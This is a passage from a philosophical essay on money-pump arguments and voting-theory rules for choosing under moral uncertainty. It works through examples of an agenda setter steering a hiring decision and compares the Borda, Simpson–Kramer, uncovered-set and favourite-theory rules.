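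The options that pass Banks's test form the *Banks set*. Each heads a chain in which every option beats all those after it, and no option outside the chain beats every option in it. For Jason, A heads the chain (A, D, B), B heads (B, C), and C heads (C, A, D). D can head only (D, B) or (D), and A beats every option in both, so D is not in the Banks set. In this case the Banks set and the uncovered set are the same.

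### What the setter can still do

With only the three original applicants, foresight doesn't reduce the recruiter's power at all. It only changes the order he needs.

| Applicant left until last | Hired if Jason judges each pair alone | Hired if he looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | C |
| B | B | A |
| C | C | B |

To get B hired, the recruiter now leaves C until last. Jason knows that keeping A would lead to C, so he chooses B while he can.

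Later options have an advantage when an agent judges each pair alone, but planning ahead reverses this. Horan shows that, for an agent that plans ahead, moving the winning option earlier never makes it lose. The last option wins only if it is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option in pairwise comparison. So if the options form a cycle, an agent that plans ahead and always compares doing nothing last will never do nothing. If there are three options in the cycle, an agent that judges each pair alone in the same order will always do nothing. An agenda setter therefore needs to know whether the agent plans ahead.

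Foresight can also make a troubling result more common. In the commander's case, bombing the factory beats making no attack, and it also beats arming the soldiers, the only option that making no attack beats. Bombing the factory therefore covers making no attack. If the commander looks ahead, none of the 24 orders leads to no attack, and 12 lead to bombing the hospital, compared with 10 if she doesn't.

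Looking ahead also takes more work, because the marking method can require a verdict on every pair. An agent that compares options in sequence to save effort may therefore lose most of that saving. The agent also cannot plan for a later offer that the setter conceals.

### How a successive agenda defeats foresight

The recruiter can still get Jason to choose D by changing the form of the agenda. He makes three offers, and this time accepting one ends the process:

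1. Hire A and lose the hospital's £200 (D), or go on.
2. Hire B, or go on.
3. Hire C, or hire A with no fee.

In the last step, Jason would choose C over A, with 70% of his credence in favour. In the second step, he would expect continuing to lead to C, so he would take B instead, with 60% in favour. His choice in the first step is therefore between D and B, and he accepts D, which wins by 70% to 30%. This loses the hospital £200, even though he could have hired A without the fee by continuing twice.

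This time, looking ahead causes the loss. If Jason had compared each offer with A, he would have refused D and B and then hired C. He would also have hired C under the usual majority rule for successive agendas.

Covering does not protect Jason here because D only has to beat B, the option he expects to choose if he goes on, and never has to beat A. Horan notes that when voters look ahead, a successive agenda can select any option in the top cycle, but an amendment agenda can select only options in the Banks set. Many legislatures mix the two forms, and for a broad class of these mixtures, the range of possible winners lies between the Banks set and the top cycle.

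To get their favourite option chosen, the setter can offer it first, then the rest of the top cycle, ordered so that each option beats the next, and finally any options outside the top cycle. An agent that looks ahead will accept the first offer.

Foresight helps when there is a Condorcet winner. Julia, the judge, rejected a retrial when she had to decide on it first. If she looks ahead, she sees that rejecting it would lead her to acquit, which she judges worse than a retrial, so she calls for the retrial.

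### The upfront money pump

The recruiter's three offers have the same structure as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's Upfront Money Pump. Their agent starts with A and is offered A−, then B, then C in exchange for it, and the process ends at the first trade. The agent prefers A− to B, B to C, and C to A. If A− is D, these are the three verdicts that Jason needs. Gustafsson credits Hervé Moulin with a similar 1983 construction in voting theory.

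Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also show how to make the loss as large as one likes. They start with a very costly version of A and make each later offer one cent cheaper, cycling through the options. An agent whose preferences aren't changed by one-cent differences pays over a million dollars in the first step.

A recruiter could do the same to Jason with 48 offers. The fee starts at £9,600 for hiring A and falls by £200 with each offer, down to £200 for hiring C, with A for free as the final alternative. As long as a £200 difference never reverses a verdict, Jason accepts the first offer because he knows the other 47 would follow if he refused, and the hospital loses £9,600.

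### How much trust in oneself the pump requires

The earliest pump against agents with foresight came from Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*. In this version, the exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to a total of three offers. Suppose the recruiter does this with the original sequence of C, B and D:

- In the third stage, Jason would accept whatever the recruiter offered.
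- In the second stage, if he had C, accepting B would lead to D and refusing it would lead to B, so he would accept. If he still had A, accepting C would lead to B and refusing it would lead to C, so he would again accept.
- In the first stage, accepting C therefore leads to D, and refusing it leads to B. He accepts, and goes on to accept all three offers.

This reasoning relies on Jason expecting to choose correctly even after he has made a mistake. Suppose he thinks that if he accepted the first offer, he would then wrongly stop at C. He would now expect C from accepting and B from refusing, so he should refuse. Accepting would therefore be a mistake, and the error he predicts would happen only after it. Ruling out such a prediction requires the demanding assumption that a person who has just chosen irrationally should still trust themselves to choose rationally next time.

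The upfront pump avoids this problem because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the process. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to do so, as long as it has made no irrational choice. Suppose Jason could rationally turn down D. He would then reach the second offer still trusting himself. If he could rationally turn down B as well, he would expect to choose C in the last step. But B beats C, so turning down B would be irrational, and he would take B. Since D beats B, turning down D would also be irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

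*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) uses similarly modest assumptions to give a pump against people who prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, or the reverse. It also avoids assuming that an agent expects to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

An agent that doesn't look ahead escapes the upfront pump. Gustafsson's "A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated", published in *Mind*, presents a single pump meant to exploit agents who judge each choice alone, agents who plan naively, and agents with minimal foresight.

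Sometimes an exploiter doesn't need to know how far the agent looks ahead. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss a money pump by Tom Dougherty in which the agent starts with one unit of each option. Suppose Jason has three similar posts to fill and has provisionally chosen A for one, B for another and C for the third, with more applicants of each kind available. For a single £200 fee, the recruiter offers to replace the A with a C, the original C with a B, and the original B with an A. If Jason judges each post separately, each change is an improvement whatever he does about the others. He ends up with one applicant of each kind, as before, and the hospital has lost £200.

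Gustafsson and Rabinowicz do not think this pump fully succeeds. It assumes that the value of hiring one applicant does not depend on who fills the other posts, which may well be false on Jason's theories. It also assumes that accepting one offer won't make the agent less rational about the next. The pump is still a useful warning for an agent that makes many similar decisions, because foresight doesn't help when each decision looks right whatever the agent does in the others.

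### Refusing to start down a bad path

In *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, Ahmed (2016) proposes a different defence, called *self-regulation*. As Gustafsson explains it, an agent should avoid any choice that could lead, through further permitted choices, to an outcome it would not have chosen from the full list. The agent may make such a choice only if it has no alternative.

Suppose Jason uses the uncovered set to decide which options he could choose from the full list. That excludes D, so he turns down the first offer in the upfront pump. He then takes B over C, and the hospital keeps its £200. This is an improvement, but the recruiter still controls who gets the job, and has succeeded if he wanted B all along.

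Gustafsson's main objection is that the argument for accepting D still applies, because Jason knows that turning it down will lead to B, and he judges D better than B. Ahmed replies that self-regulating agents avoid exploitation even if they are irrational. Gustafsson calls this reply irrelevant to his question, which is whether cyclic preferences are irrational. But it is relevant to whether an agent can protect itself, and on that question Ahmed is right about the upfront pump.

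Ahmed also suggests that an agent should take the option that, given its later choices, leads to the outcome it would have picked from all the available plans. Gustafsson thinks this assumes what Ahmed needs to show, because it is nearly the same as self-regulation.

Gustafsson then gives a pump that self-regulation does not stop. Suppose Jason has decided to draw lots among A, B and C, with an equal chance for each. Before the draw, the recruiter offers to leave him alone in exchange for £200 of the hospital's money. If Jason refuses, the recruiter will wait for the result and make one of these offers, each with a £400 fee:

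| Applicant drawn | Replacement offered | Credence in favour |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 70% |
| B | A | 70% |
| C | B | 60% |

If the fee is small enough not to reverse these verdicts, Jason will accept any of the three. Refusing the first deal therefore leads to an equal chance of each applicant and a £400 loss, while accepting it leads to the same chances and a £200 loss. He would not choose either outcome over a free draw, so both of his current options lead to something he would not have chosen. Self-regulation therefore forbids neither option, and he pays the £200.

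This pump requires Jason's theories to rank lotteries as well as outcomes, but not to measure value. Each theory only has to rank the lower fee as better when every applicant has the same chance either way. Jason can avoid this pump by not drawing lots, but an agent that is uncertain about the results of its choices may not have that option.

### Choosing a plan and keeping to it

Jason could also decide at the start to turn down every paid offer and hire A, and then do so. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) reports that he described it as a "cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves".

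This idea suits an agent divided among theories unusually well. All of Jason's theories rank hiring A for free above D, the result of deciding one step at a time, so they would all endorse a binding plan to hire her. But at the last step, theories with 70% of his credence favour switching to C.

Gustafsson considers six accounts of how resolve might work and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. The table shows how each account applies to Jason's last step.

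| Account | How Jason keeps to A | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against the verdict | He chooses A while still judging C better | It is irrational to choose against one's own overall preference |
| Revising the verdict | Adopting the plan makes him judge A better | If he has to change his preferences to escape, the argument against them has succeeded |
| Removing the alternative | He makes himself unable to choose C | This is an extra option, which may be unavailable or costly |
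| Wanting to be steadfast | A higher-order preference for keeping to plans outweighs the verdict | Such a preference already belongs in his overall ranking |
| Counting the plan as part of the outcome | "A as planned" beats "C against the plan" | Having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to keep to it |
| Keeping to the plan unless the verdict is against it | He doesn't, because C beats A | This does not stop the upfront pump |

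Some of these objections are weaker in practice than in theory. If Jason can sign a contract with A before he meets the recruiter, he is safe, even if this changes the decision problem. Under some of his theories, a promise to A would also give him a moral reason to keep to the plan, which a private resolution might not.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* raises the more practical question of whether people are psychologically capable of such resolve. Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute agent can't be exploited in his pump, but denies that rationality requires resolve. He suggests that rationality applies to individual acts, not to sequences of them. An agent could then make each choice rationally and still do badly overall.

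Isaac Levi used a similar point to dismiss money pumps that work over time. He argued that the agent never chooses something worse than another option it has at that moment, because it can't now control what it will choose later. Gustafsson answers a related objection by pointing out that the only reason Jason cannot rely on himself to reach A is that his preferences form a cycle. Even if his first choice is sensible, his preferences keep him from reaching an option he could have had for free.

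Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, draws the more limited conclusion that agents who intend to make their decisions separately should avoid cyclic preferences, because a pump works only on agents who decide that way. This seems the right lesson for Jason. Deciding everything at once would protect him from D, but it is often impractical, particularly when the choices are spread over months.

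### When the plans themselves form a cycle

A resolute agent still has to decide which plan to adopt. In the upfront pump, Jason has four plans, one leading to each of A, B, C and D. If he compares them two at a time, he gets the same cycle as before. The order in which he considers the plans can then determine which one he adopts and, because he is resolute, carries out. Someone who helps him plan can influence that order.

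Rabinowicz calls a cycle *benign* if some of its options are still worth choosing when the agent considers them all together, and *vicious* if none are. He argues that a resolute agent escapes the pump if the cycle is benign but is in much worse trouble if it is vicious.

Jason's cycle is vicious if he can only compare pairs and reject whatever loses, but benign if he applies My Favourite Option to the full list, because that rule picks C. To carry out a plan to choose C in the upfront pump, he must refuse D, then refuse B even though 60% of his credence favours B over C, and finally choose C over A.

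If Jason can keep to this plan, the recruiter gains nothing by reordering the offers. But his choice then depends entirely on the rule for the full list, and he must ignore any pairwise verdict that conflicts with the plan. The recruiter could still influence the choice by adding or removing applicants.

### Refusing every offer

An agent could avoid all this planning by keeping what it has. The forum post *Money Pump Arguments Assume Memoryless Agents* describes this strategy as "I'll just refuse the trade". It works in the upfront pump. Jason starts with A, refuses every trade, and hires her without paying a fee.

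But the starting point now decides the outcome. If the recruiter can get Jason to treat B as the provisional choice, Jason will hire B, although he has 70% credence in theories that favour A. If the recruiter starts him with D, he will keep D, a dominated option, and refuse a free switch to A, even though all three of his theories recommend the switch.

Jason could make an exception for changes that every theory favours. He would then replace D with A, and such changes could never lead him in a circle, because no theory's ranking contains a cycle. But if he started with B, he would still keep it, because his 30% credence in non-consequentialism would block a switch to A. The recruiter would then only need to get B's name onto the form first, rather than make three offers in a carefully chosen order.

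## Rules that judge all the options at once

The recruiter could steer Jason because Jason never considered all three applicants together. Suppose he instead waits until applications close and applies a single rule to all three at once. If the rule uses only his credences and his theories' rankings, the result will be the same whatever order the applicants arrived in, so the recruiter can't change it by rearranging the interviews.

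Judging all the applicants at once takes more work than comparing them as they come, and early applicants may withdraw before the last ones arrive. Someone also has to decide who goes on the list.

### Two ways to score a full list

The *margin* of X over Y is the credence in theories that rank X above Y minus the credence in theories that rank Y above X. Applicant A's margin over B is 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points, and B's margin over A is −40.

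The Simpson–Kramer method looks only at each option's worst result, and picks the option for which this number is smallest:

heaviest defeat of X = the largest margin that any other option has over X

The Borda Rule counts every result, and picks the option with the highest total:

Borda score of X = the sum of X's margins over all the other options

MacAskill and colleagues define the Borda score theory by theory, which gives the same number. For each theory, they take the number of options ranked below X, subtract the number ranked above it, and multiply by the agent's credence in that theory. They then add the results. Applicant C comes last on virtue theory, second on non-consequentialism and first on consequentialism, so C scores (−2 × 30) + (0 × 30) + (2 × 40) = 20.

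| Applicant | Margin over A | Margin over B | Margin over C | Heaviest defeat | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +40 | −40 | 40 | 0 |
| B | −40 | – | +20 | 40 | −20 |
| C | +40 | −20 | – | 20 | +20 |

Both rules pick C, but they can disagree in other cases. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a round-robin tennis tournament. One player wins every match, but always in a final-set tiebreak. Another loses to that player by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. Simpson–Kramer favours the unbeaten player, while the Borda Rule favours the other. MacAskill and colleagues don't think it is obvious which approach suits moral uncertainty.

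Neither rule can select a dominated option. If every theory ranks X above Y, then X has more options below it and fewer above it than Y does on every theory, so its Borda score is higher. Under Simpson–Kramer, Y has a defeat of 100 points. At least one option always avoids a defeat that large, because unanimous verdicts cannot form a cycle, so Y cannot win. Jason would therefore not pay the hospital's £200 if he judged all four of the recruiter's options together.

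### Removing an applicant who would not have been hired

Suppose Jason has settled on C, but A accepts another job before he offers C the position. He applies the Borda Rule to the two remaining candidates. B now scores +20 and C scores −20, so A's withdrawal changes his choice from C to B, even though he was not going to hire A.

This violates a condition called *Contraction Consistency*. If an agent removes only options that its rule did not select, the rule should still select exactly the same options.

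The Simpson–Kramer method violates the condition in the same case, and so would any rule that picks one option from Jason's full list and follows the majority of his credence when only two are left. Whichever applicant the rule picks, one of the others beats that applicant, so removing the third changes the rule's choice. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, regards some dependence on the list as unavoidable for methods that combine rankings, citing Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem.

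The recruiter can therefore still get B hired by keeping A off the list, or by finding her a job elsewhere. He can also tell Jason that B and C are the finalists and ask him to compare them again. If Jason treats the finalists as a new list, he switches to B.

MacAskill and colleagues say they are unsure how strong this objection is. They consider two reasons for insisting on Contraction Consistency and find neither compelling. One is the threat of money pumps, which they doubt because of Ahmed's work. However, an agent that scores each new pair separately can still end up with D. Gustafsson has also extended a separate argument about sequences of choices to the Borda Rule.

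The other reason is tactical voting. If Jason's virtue theory were misreported as ranking B first and A second, the Borda Rule would select B instead of C, the applicant that virtue theory ranks last. MacAskill and colleagues again reply that theories cannot lie, but the recruiter needs only some say over who applies to manipulate the result.

MacAskill and colleagues also discuss a *broad* version of the Borda Rule, which would satisfy the condition. It would score each option against every conceivable option, whereas the *narrow* version they prefer scores each option against the others on the current list. Under the broad version, each option would have one permanent score, whatever else was on the list, so the agent's choices would not form a cycle even if it compared options two at a time.

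A broad rule would therefore eliminate agenda control altogether, but nobody knows how to apply it. To score an applicant, Jason would need to know where that applicant ranks among all conceivable options on each of his theories. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version for this reason, and because the narrow version helps with theories that leave some options incomparable. They accept that someone who finds Contraction Consistency compelling could reasonably choose the broad version.

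A permanent ranking must also contradict some of Jason's pairwise verdicts. For example, if A, B and C were the only conceivable applicants, the broad rule would always rank them C, A, B. Jason would then hire C over B even when only those two were available, although 60% of his credence favours B.

### Adding an option that nobody would choose

Under the narrow Borda Rule, the recruiter can also get B hired by adding an option to the list, such as hiring B and taking a £200 fee from the hospital. All of Jason's theories rank this option just below hiring B without the fee, so it cannot win, but it changes the other options' scores.

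| Options on the list | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of added option | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | −20 | +20 | – | C |
| B, C | – | +20 | −20 | – | B |
| A, B, C and a worse version of A | +100 | −60 | +60 | −100 | A |
| A, B, C and a worse version of B | +40 | +80 | 0 | −120 | B |

B gains 100 points because every theory ranks B above the worse version. A also beats the worse version and gains 40 points, while C loses to it and drops by 20. B had the lowest score of the three and now has the highest.

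The third row contains exactly the options from the recruiter's money pump. If Jason applied the Borda Rule to all of them at once, he would refuse the fee, but its presence on the list would still make him hire A instead of C.

Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the Borda Rule "highly and implausibly sensitive" to dominated options and minor variants. Neither addition in the table changes the result under the Simpson–Kramer method, because C's heaviest defeat stays the same: it loses by only 20 points to both B and the worse version of B. But the method is only a partial defence against the recruiter, because he can still get B hired by keeping A off the list.

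### Splitting one option in two

Even a harmless redescription of the options can change the Borda winner. MacAskill and colleagues show this with an example from the philosopher Graham Oddie. A runaway train is about to kill five people. Sophie can do nothing (A), flick a switch that diverts the train and kills one person (B), or push a large man onto the track, which stops the train but kills him (C). She divides her credence among three theories:

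- 40% in utilitarianism, which ranks them B, C, A.
- 30% in a simple Kantian theory, which ranks A first and treats B and C as equally bad.
- 30% in a more sophisticated Kantian theory, which ranks them A, B, C.

B scores 50, A scores 40 and C scores −90, so under the Borda Rule Sophie should flick the switch. Now suppose she notices that she can flick it to the left or to the right, with the same effect. If she counts these as two options, each still scores 50, but A now scores 60 and C scores −160, so under the rule she should do nothing.

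Doing nothing gains from the split because both Kantian theories, with 60% of her credence, now rank it above three options instead of two. The same 60% makes A the Condorcet winner on both lists, so Simpson–Kramer and an amendment agenda in any order would pick A from either list.

MacAskill and colleagues repair the Borda Rule by giving each option a size, which they call a *measure*. The sizes of all the options add up to 1. An option's score on a theory is then the total size of the options the theory ranks below it, minus the total size of those it ranks above it. The interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* illustrates size with drinking tea tomorrow, which takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea with one's left hand tomorrow at 3pm.

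If each of Sophie's three options has size 1/3, B scores 16.7, A scores 13.3 and C scores −30. Splitting B into flicking the switch left and flicking it right divides B's third between them, and no score changes. The measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options. If the options below A have sizes 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their total size is 1/2.

### Who decides how large an option is

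The repair moves the setter's power from the number of options to their sizes. MacAskill and colleagues say that unequal sizes would make no difference to their argument. That is true of splitting, since the parts always add up to the original, but unequal sizes can change which option wins. With sizes *a*, *b* and *c* for Sophie's three options, A scores 20*b* + 20*c* and B scores 70*c* − 20*a*. Flicking the switch wins only if

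70*c* − 20*a* > 20*b* + 20*c*, or *c* > 2/7

Sophie's choice between flicking the switch and doing nothing therefore depends on the size of the option of pushing the man, which she will not take. If its size is one third, she flicks the switch, and if it is one quarter, she does nothing.

Jason's case is just as sensitive to the sizes. He hires C if A's size is above 0.2 and B's is below 0.4. If the sizes of A, B and C are 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5, he hires B. If they are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25, he hires A. Whoever sets the sizes can get any of the three hired without adding or removing anyone.

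MacAskill and colleagues specify that an option's size need not reflect how likely the agent thinks it is, so Jason can't find the sizes by predicting his own behaviour. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that any natural way to define a measure avoids making the result implausibly sensitive to irrelevant facts about the situation.

The repair also works only for exact duplicates. Suppose each applicant has a third of the total size, and the recruiter adds the slightly worse version of B, which takes half of B's share. B then scores 10, C scores 6.7 and A scores 0, so B still gets the job. C would win only if the worse version took less than two-fifths of B's share.

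Nehring proposes taking the weights from the rankings themselves. His Pluri-Borda rule still counts how many voters prefer an option to each alternative, but it weights each alternative according to the pattern of preferences. This is more promising than a measure that somebody has to choose, because a setter who cannot alter the rankings cannot choose the weights directly.

### When new arguments lead the wrong way

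Simpson–Kramer has done better than the Borda Rule so far, but MacAskill and colleagues reject it along with every other *Condorcet method*, meaning any rule that always selects a Condorcet winner when there is one. They object that such methods respond badly when an agent changes its credences.

Their condition is called *Updating Consistency*. Suppose a theory ranks X above Y, and the agent's rule does too. If the agent becomes more confident in that theory and proportionally reduces its credences in the others, the rule should still rank X above Y.

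Simpson–Kramer fails this test when new arguments raise the commander's credence in her strictest theory from 1/16 to 1/4. That theory ranks her options, from best to worst, as making no attack, arming her soldiers heavily, bombing the factory, and bombing the hospital.

| Option | Heaviest defeat before | Heaviest defeat after | Borda score before | Borda score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the hospital | 37.5 | 50 | +37.5 | −30 |
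| Bomb the factory | 37.5 | 10 | +25 | 0 |
| Make no attack | 50 | 20 | −62.5 | +10 |
| Arm the soldiers heavily | 25 | 40 | 0 | +20 |

When the commander becomes more confident in one theory, Simpson–Kramer moves her from arming her soldiers to bombing the factory, which that theory ranks lower. The Borda Rule moves her from bombing the hospital, the theory's last choice, to arming her soldiers, its second choice.

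Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method fails the corresponding test for elections, in which a new voter joins who agrees exactly with an existing one. This failure matters for control as well as consistency, because an adviser who wanted the factory bombed could get the commander to bomb it by sincerely defending a theory that ranks bombing third out of four options.

The voting rules that pass the test are mostly *scoring rules*, which give an option points for its position in each ranking. My Favourite Option is a scoring rule that gives one point for first place and none for any other place. MacAskill and colleagues reject it because it ignores everything below first place.

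A further condition, called Cancellation, is meant to single out the Borda Rule. It requires that all the options be equally appropriate if the agent's credence is evenly split on every pair of options. H. P. Young proved in 1974 that the Borda Rule is the only scoring rule that meets the version of this condition for elections.

Cancellation is open to doubt. If an agent has 50% credence in a theory that ranks three options A, B, C and 50% in one that ranks them C, B, A, then B looks like a sensible compromise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that favouring B would be a form of risk aversion, and that an agent who is risk-neutral when averaging values should be risk-neutral here too. This reply is hard to apply to merely ordinal theories, because their rankings don't show whether B is close to the best option or the worst.

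### Grouping theories before counting them

Updating Consistency is also a problem for an agent that combines its theories in stages. If some theories share a numerical scale and others only rank the options, the agent might average those that share a scale, treat the result as one theory with their combined credence, and then hold a vote.

MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which an ordinal theory with 4/9 of the credence ranks A first, B second and C third. Two other theories share a scale. One has 2/9 of the credence and values A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and the other has 3/9 and values them at 0, 10 and 20. Their credence-weighted average favours C, so their combined 5/9 counts for C, and C wins. If the agent gives up the theory with 2/9, the remaining two have 4/7 and 3/7, and A wins, even though the abandoned theory ranked A first.

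Grouping can change the result even when there are only two options. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, describes Dorothy, who can save five people from a runaway truck only by destroying it, along with its innocent driver and a load of priceless art. She has four theories:

- 30% in hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain and values destroying the truck at −30 and holding fire at −100.
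- 30% in a pluralist theory that also counts beauty and values them at −230 and −100.
- 25% in a duty-based theory that requires her to destroy the truck.
- 15% in another duty-based theory that forbids it.

If Dorothy counts the theories separately, 55% of her credence favours destroying the truck. If she first averages hedonism and pluralism, the average is −130 for destroying it and −100 for holding fire. Their combined 60% then counts against destroying the truck, which brings the total against it to 75%.

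This resembles drawing electoral districts, where the boundaries can decide a result without changing any votes. Tarsney limits the freedom to choose the groups by sorting theories according to what they have in common, such as the kind of scale they use and the values they share. But an adviser would still change what Dorothy did by persuading her that her hedonism and her pluralism did not share a scale.

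### The uncovered set

Tarsney also objects that the Borda Rule treats ordinal theories as if they measured value. In its simplest form, the rule gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, so the option third from last gets exactly twice as many points as the one second from last. In an election, ranks may roughly indicate how strongly voters feel, but a merely ordinal theory has no such strengths for ranks to indicate.

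A defender of the Borda Rule could reply that adding up pairwise margins gives the same result and uses only credences. They would still have to explain why a win over one option should make up for a loss to another when no theory specifies how much either comparison matters.

Tarsney's alternative is the uncovered set, discussed earlier as a limit on where an agent with foresight could end up. As a decision rule, it allows an agent to choose any option that no other option covers. Unlike the Borda Rule, it doesn't assume that ranks represent amounts of value or that options have sizes.

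The rule excludes every dominated option, since such an option is always covered. *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality* (2015) proves the stronger result that the uncovered set consists of exactly those options an agent can be certain are undominated when it knows only which options beat which, and not how its theories rank them.

Because of this caution, the rule can also exclude options that are not dominated. Bombing the factory covers making no attack, so the commander is not permitted to make no attack, even though theories with 25% of her credence rank it higher.

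The uncovered set responds well when she becomes more confident in the strictest theory. Making no attack, which that theory ranks first, enters the set, and bombing the factory, which it ranks third, leaves. Every other option is in the set both before and after the change. This fits Tarsney's view that the objection to Condorcet methods has little force against this rule.

When some options tie, an agent's shortlist can depend on which definition of covering it uses. *Uncovered Sets* (Duggan 2011) compares several definitions that agree when there are no ties but can disagree otherwise. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. One definition requires a covering option to beat the other option and to lose only to options that also beat the other. It leaves A and C uncovered. Another requires that everything that beats or ties with the covering option also beats or ties with the other,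 and it leaves A and B uncovered. McKelvey's definition, which Tarsney uses, combines both requirements and leaves all three uncovered.

Theories that leave some options unranked cause further difficulties. One response, proposed in 2024, is approval voting. Each theory can approve any number of options, and the option whose approving theories have the highest total credence wins. The result can depend on how many options each theory approves. In Jason's case, C wins with 40% if each theory approves only its top option, but A and C tie at 70% if each approves its top two.

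### Who breaks the tie

In a three-way cycle, the uncovered set contains all three options. A doesn't cover B, for example, because B beats C and A loses to C. Tarsney's rule therefore rules out paying the fee but allows Jason to hire any of the candidates.

Jason still has to hire someone, so the recruiter can focus on how Jason decides. If Jason favours whichever applicant he remembers best, the recruiter can schedule B last, and the order of the interviews matters again. If Jason goes by alphabetical order, he hires A. If he picks the applicant with the lightest defeat or the highest Borda score, he hires C, but his choice is then subject to the problems of the rule he used.

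A fixed tie-breaking rule also weakens Tarsney's answer to the objection about updating. When there is a Condorcet winner, the uncovered set contains only that option. So if Jason always uses a fixed rule to pick one option from the set, he is using a Condorcet method, and Moulin's proof applies.

The verdict also still depends on which candidates are on the list. If only A and B have applied, A covers B, and Jason must hire A. The recruiter can make hiring B permissible by finding C, and then compulsory by removing A.

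Drawing lots would stop the recruiter from exploiting Jason's habits, but it would make splitting options useful again. Suppose B could start on any of ten dates, and the date makes no difference under any of Jason's theories. The ten versions of B tie with one another, and no option covers any of them. If Jason draws one option at random from the uncovered set, B has ten chances out of twelve. He could draw among people instead, but then he would have to decide which differences between options are too small to count.

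## Rules that follow one theory, draw lots or fix a common scale

Jason could use My Favourite Theory and follow only the theory in which he has most credence, instead of weighing his theories against one another as in every rule he has tried so far. He has most credence in consequentialism, at 40%, which ranks the applicants C, A, B. He therefore hires C whatever order he compares the applicants in, two at a time.

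### Following a single theory

These verdicts cannot form a cycle because they repeat one theory's ranking. Changing the list alters Jason's choice only if C withdraws or someone whom consequentialism ranks above C applies. He never pays the hospital's £200, because the fee is a loss under consequentialism.

This protection lasts only while the agent's credences are steady and his favourite theory is consistent. Gustafsson accepts that an agent whose favourite theory is vulnerable to a pump will be vulnerable too, but he blames the theory rather than the rule.

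If the favourite theory ranks two options equally, the simplest form of the rule permits either, even when every other theory ranks the same one higher. In the version that Gustafsson and Torpman defended in 2014, the ranking of the next most credible theory then applies. This avoids cycles when every theory ranks all the options, but cycles can return when a theory leaves some options uncompared. Suppose the favourite theory ranks X above Y but does not compare Z with either, while the second theory ranks them Y, Z, X. The rule then puts X over Y by the first theory, and Y over Z and Z over X by the second, which forms a cycle.

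The drawback of this stability is that the agent ignores most of what it believes. Julia, for example, would follow utilitarianism and convict the defendant, although theories with a combined 65% of her credence rank conviction last.

The rule's result also depends on how the agent counts theories. Suppose Jason realises that his consequentialism covers two views that differ slightly on how much priority to give the worst-off. Both rank the applicants C, A, B, but each has only 20%, so C cannot win. If the recruiter then persuades him that his virtue theory also covers two views, with 15% each, non-consequentialism becomes the favourite and Jason hires B, even though no theory's ranking of the applicants has changed.

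Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two views count as versions of one theory if and only if the agent is certain that they will never face a choice on which the views prescribe different acts. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. These versions differ only in rare cases, but the test counts them as separate theories, so Tracy must follow utilitarianism even when all 98 conflict with it.

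Gustafsson answers that this objection rests on one of two assumptions. The first is My Favourite Option, which leads back to cycles. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a principled way to group theories and My Favourite Theory can use it. This second point doesn't supply the grouping, and an agent without one can still be manipulated by someone who splits theories into finer versions.

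### When credences are about to change

Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory in 2022 for a different reason, involving agents who expect to learn something. Suppose a trustee of a wildlife fund has 50% credence in T1, on which the welfare of individual animals matters, and 50% in T2, on which the survival of species matters. Both theories measure value, but there is no exchange rate between their units.

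She is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of the two theories by 10 percentage points, and she thinks it equally likely to support either. The proposal she then receives will depend on which theory the paper supports. She can accept the proposal or keep the current programme.

| Theory the paper supports | Her credence in T1 and T2 | Proposal's value on T1 and T2 | Current programme's value on T1 and T2 |
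|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 60%, 40% | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
| T2 | 40%, 60% | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

If she follows her favourite theory, she accepts the proposal in both cases. To see how good this plan is on T1, suppose that T1 is true and ask how likely the paper is to support it:

1. The chance that the paper supports T1 is 0.5, and her credence in T1 would then be 0.6. The chance that the paper supports T1 and T1 is true is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.
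2. Her credence in T1 before reading is 0.5. If T1 is true, the chance that the paper supports it is therefore 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.
3. The expected value of her plan on T1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

The case is symmetrical, so the plan is also worth 3.4 on T2. Turning down both proposals is worth 4 on each theory. For a shift of size e, following the favourite is worth

(1/2 + e) × 5 + (1/2 − e) × 1 = 3 + 4e

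which is below 4 whenever e is less than 1/4. The argument never compares a unit of T1 with a unit of T2. It only compares the two plans on T1, and then again on T2.

The trustee's loss is milder than Jason's in the money pump, where he was certain to end up with something worse on all his theories. Her plan is worse only in expectation, and she gets 5 instead of 4 if T1 is true and the paper supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes the pump against My Favourite Option as the worse of the two failures.

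The figure of 0.6 in step 2 could be disputed, because the truth of T1 doesn't cause the paper to come out in its favour. Perhaps she should use 0.5 on either theory, which would make her plan even worse, worth only 3. But Gustafsson rejects this calculation because it would also count against maximising expected choiceworthiness in some cases where the theories share a scale.

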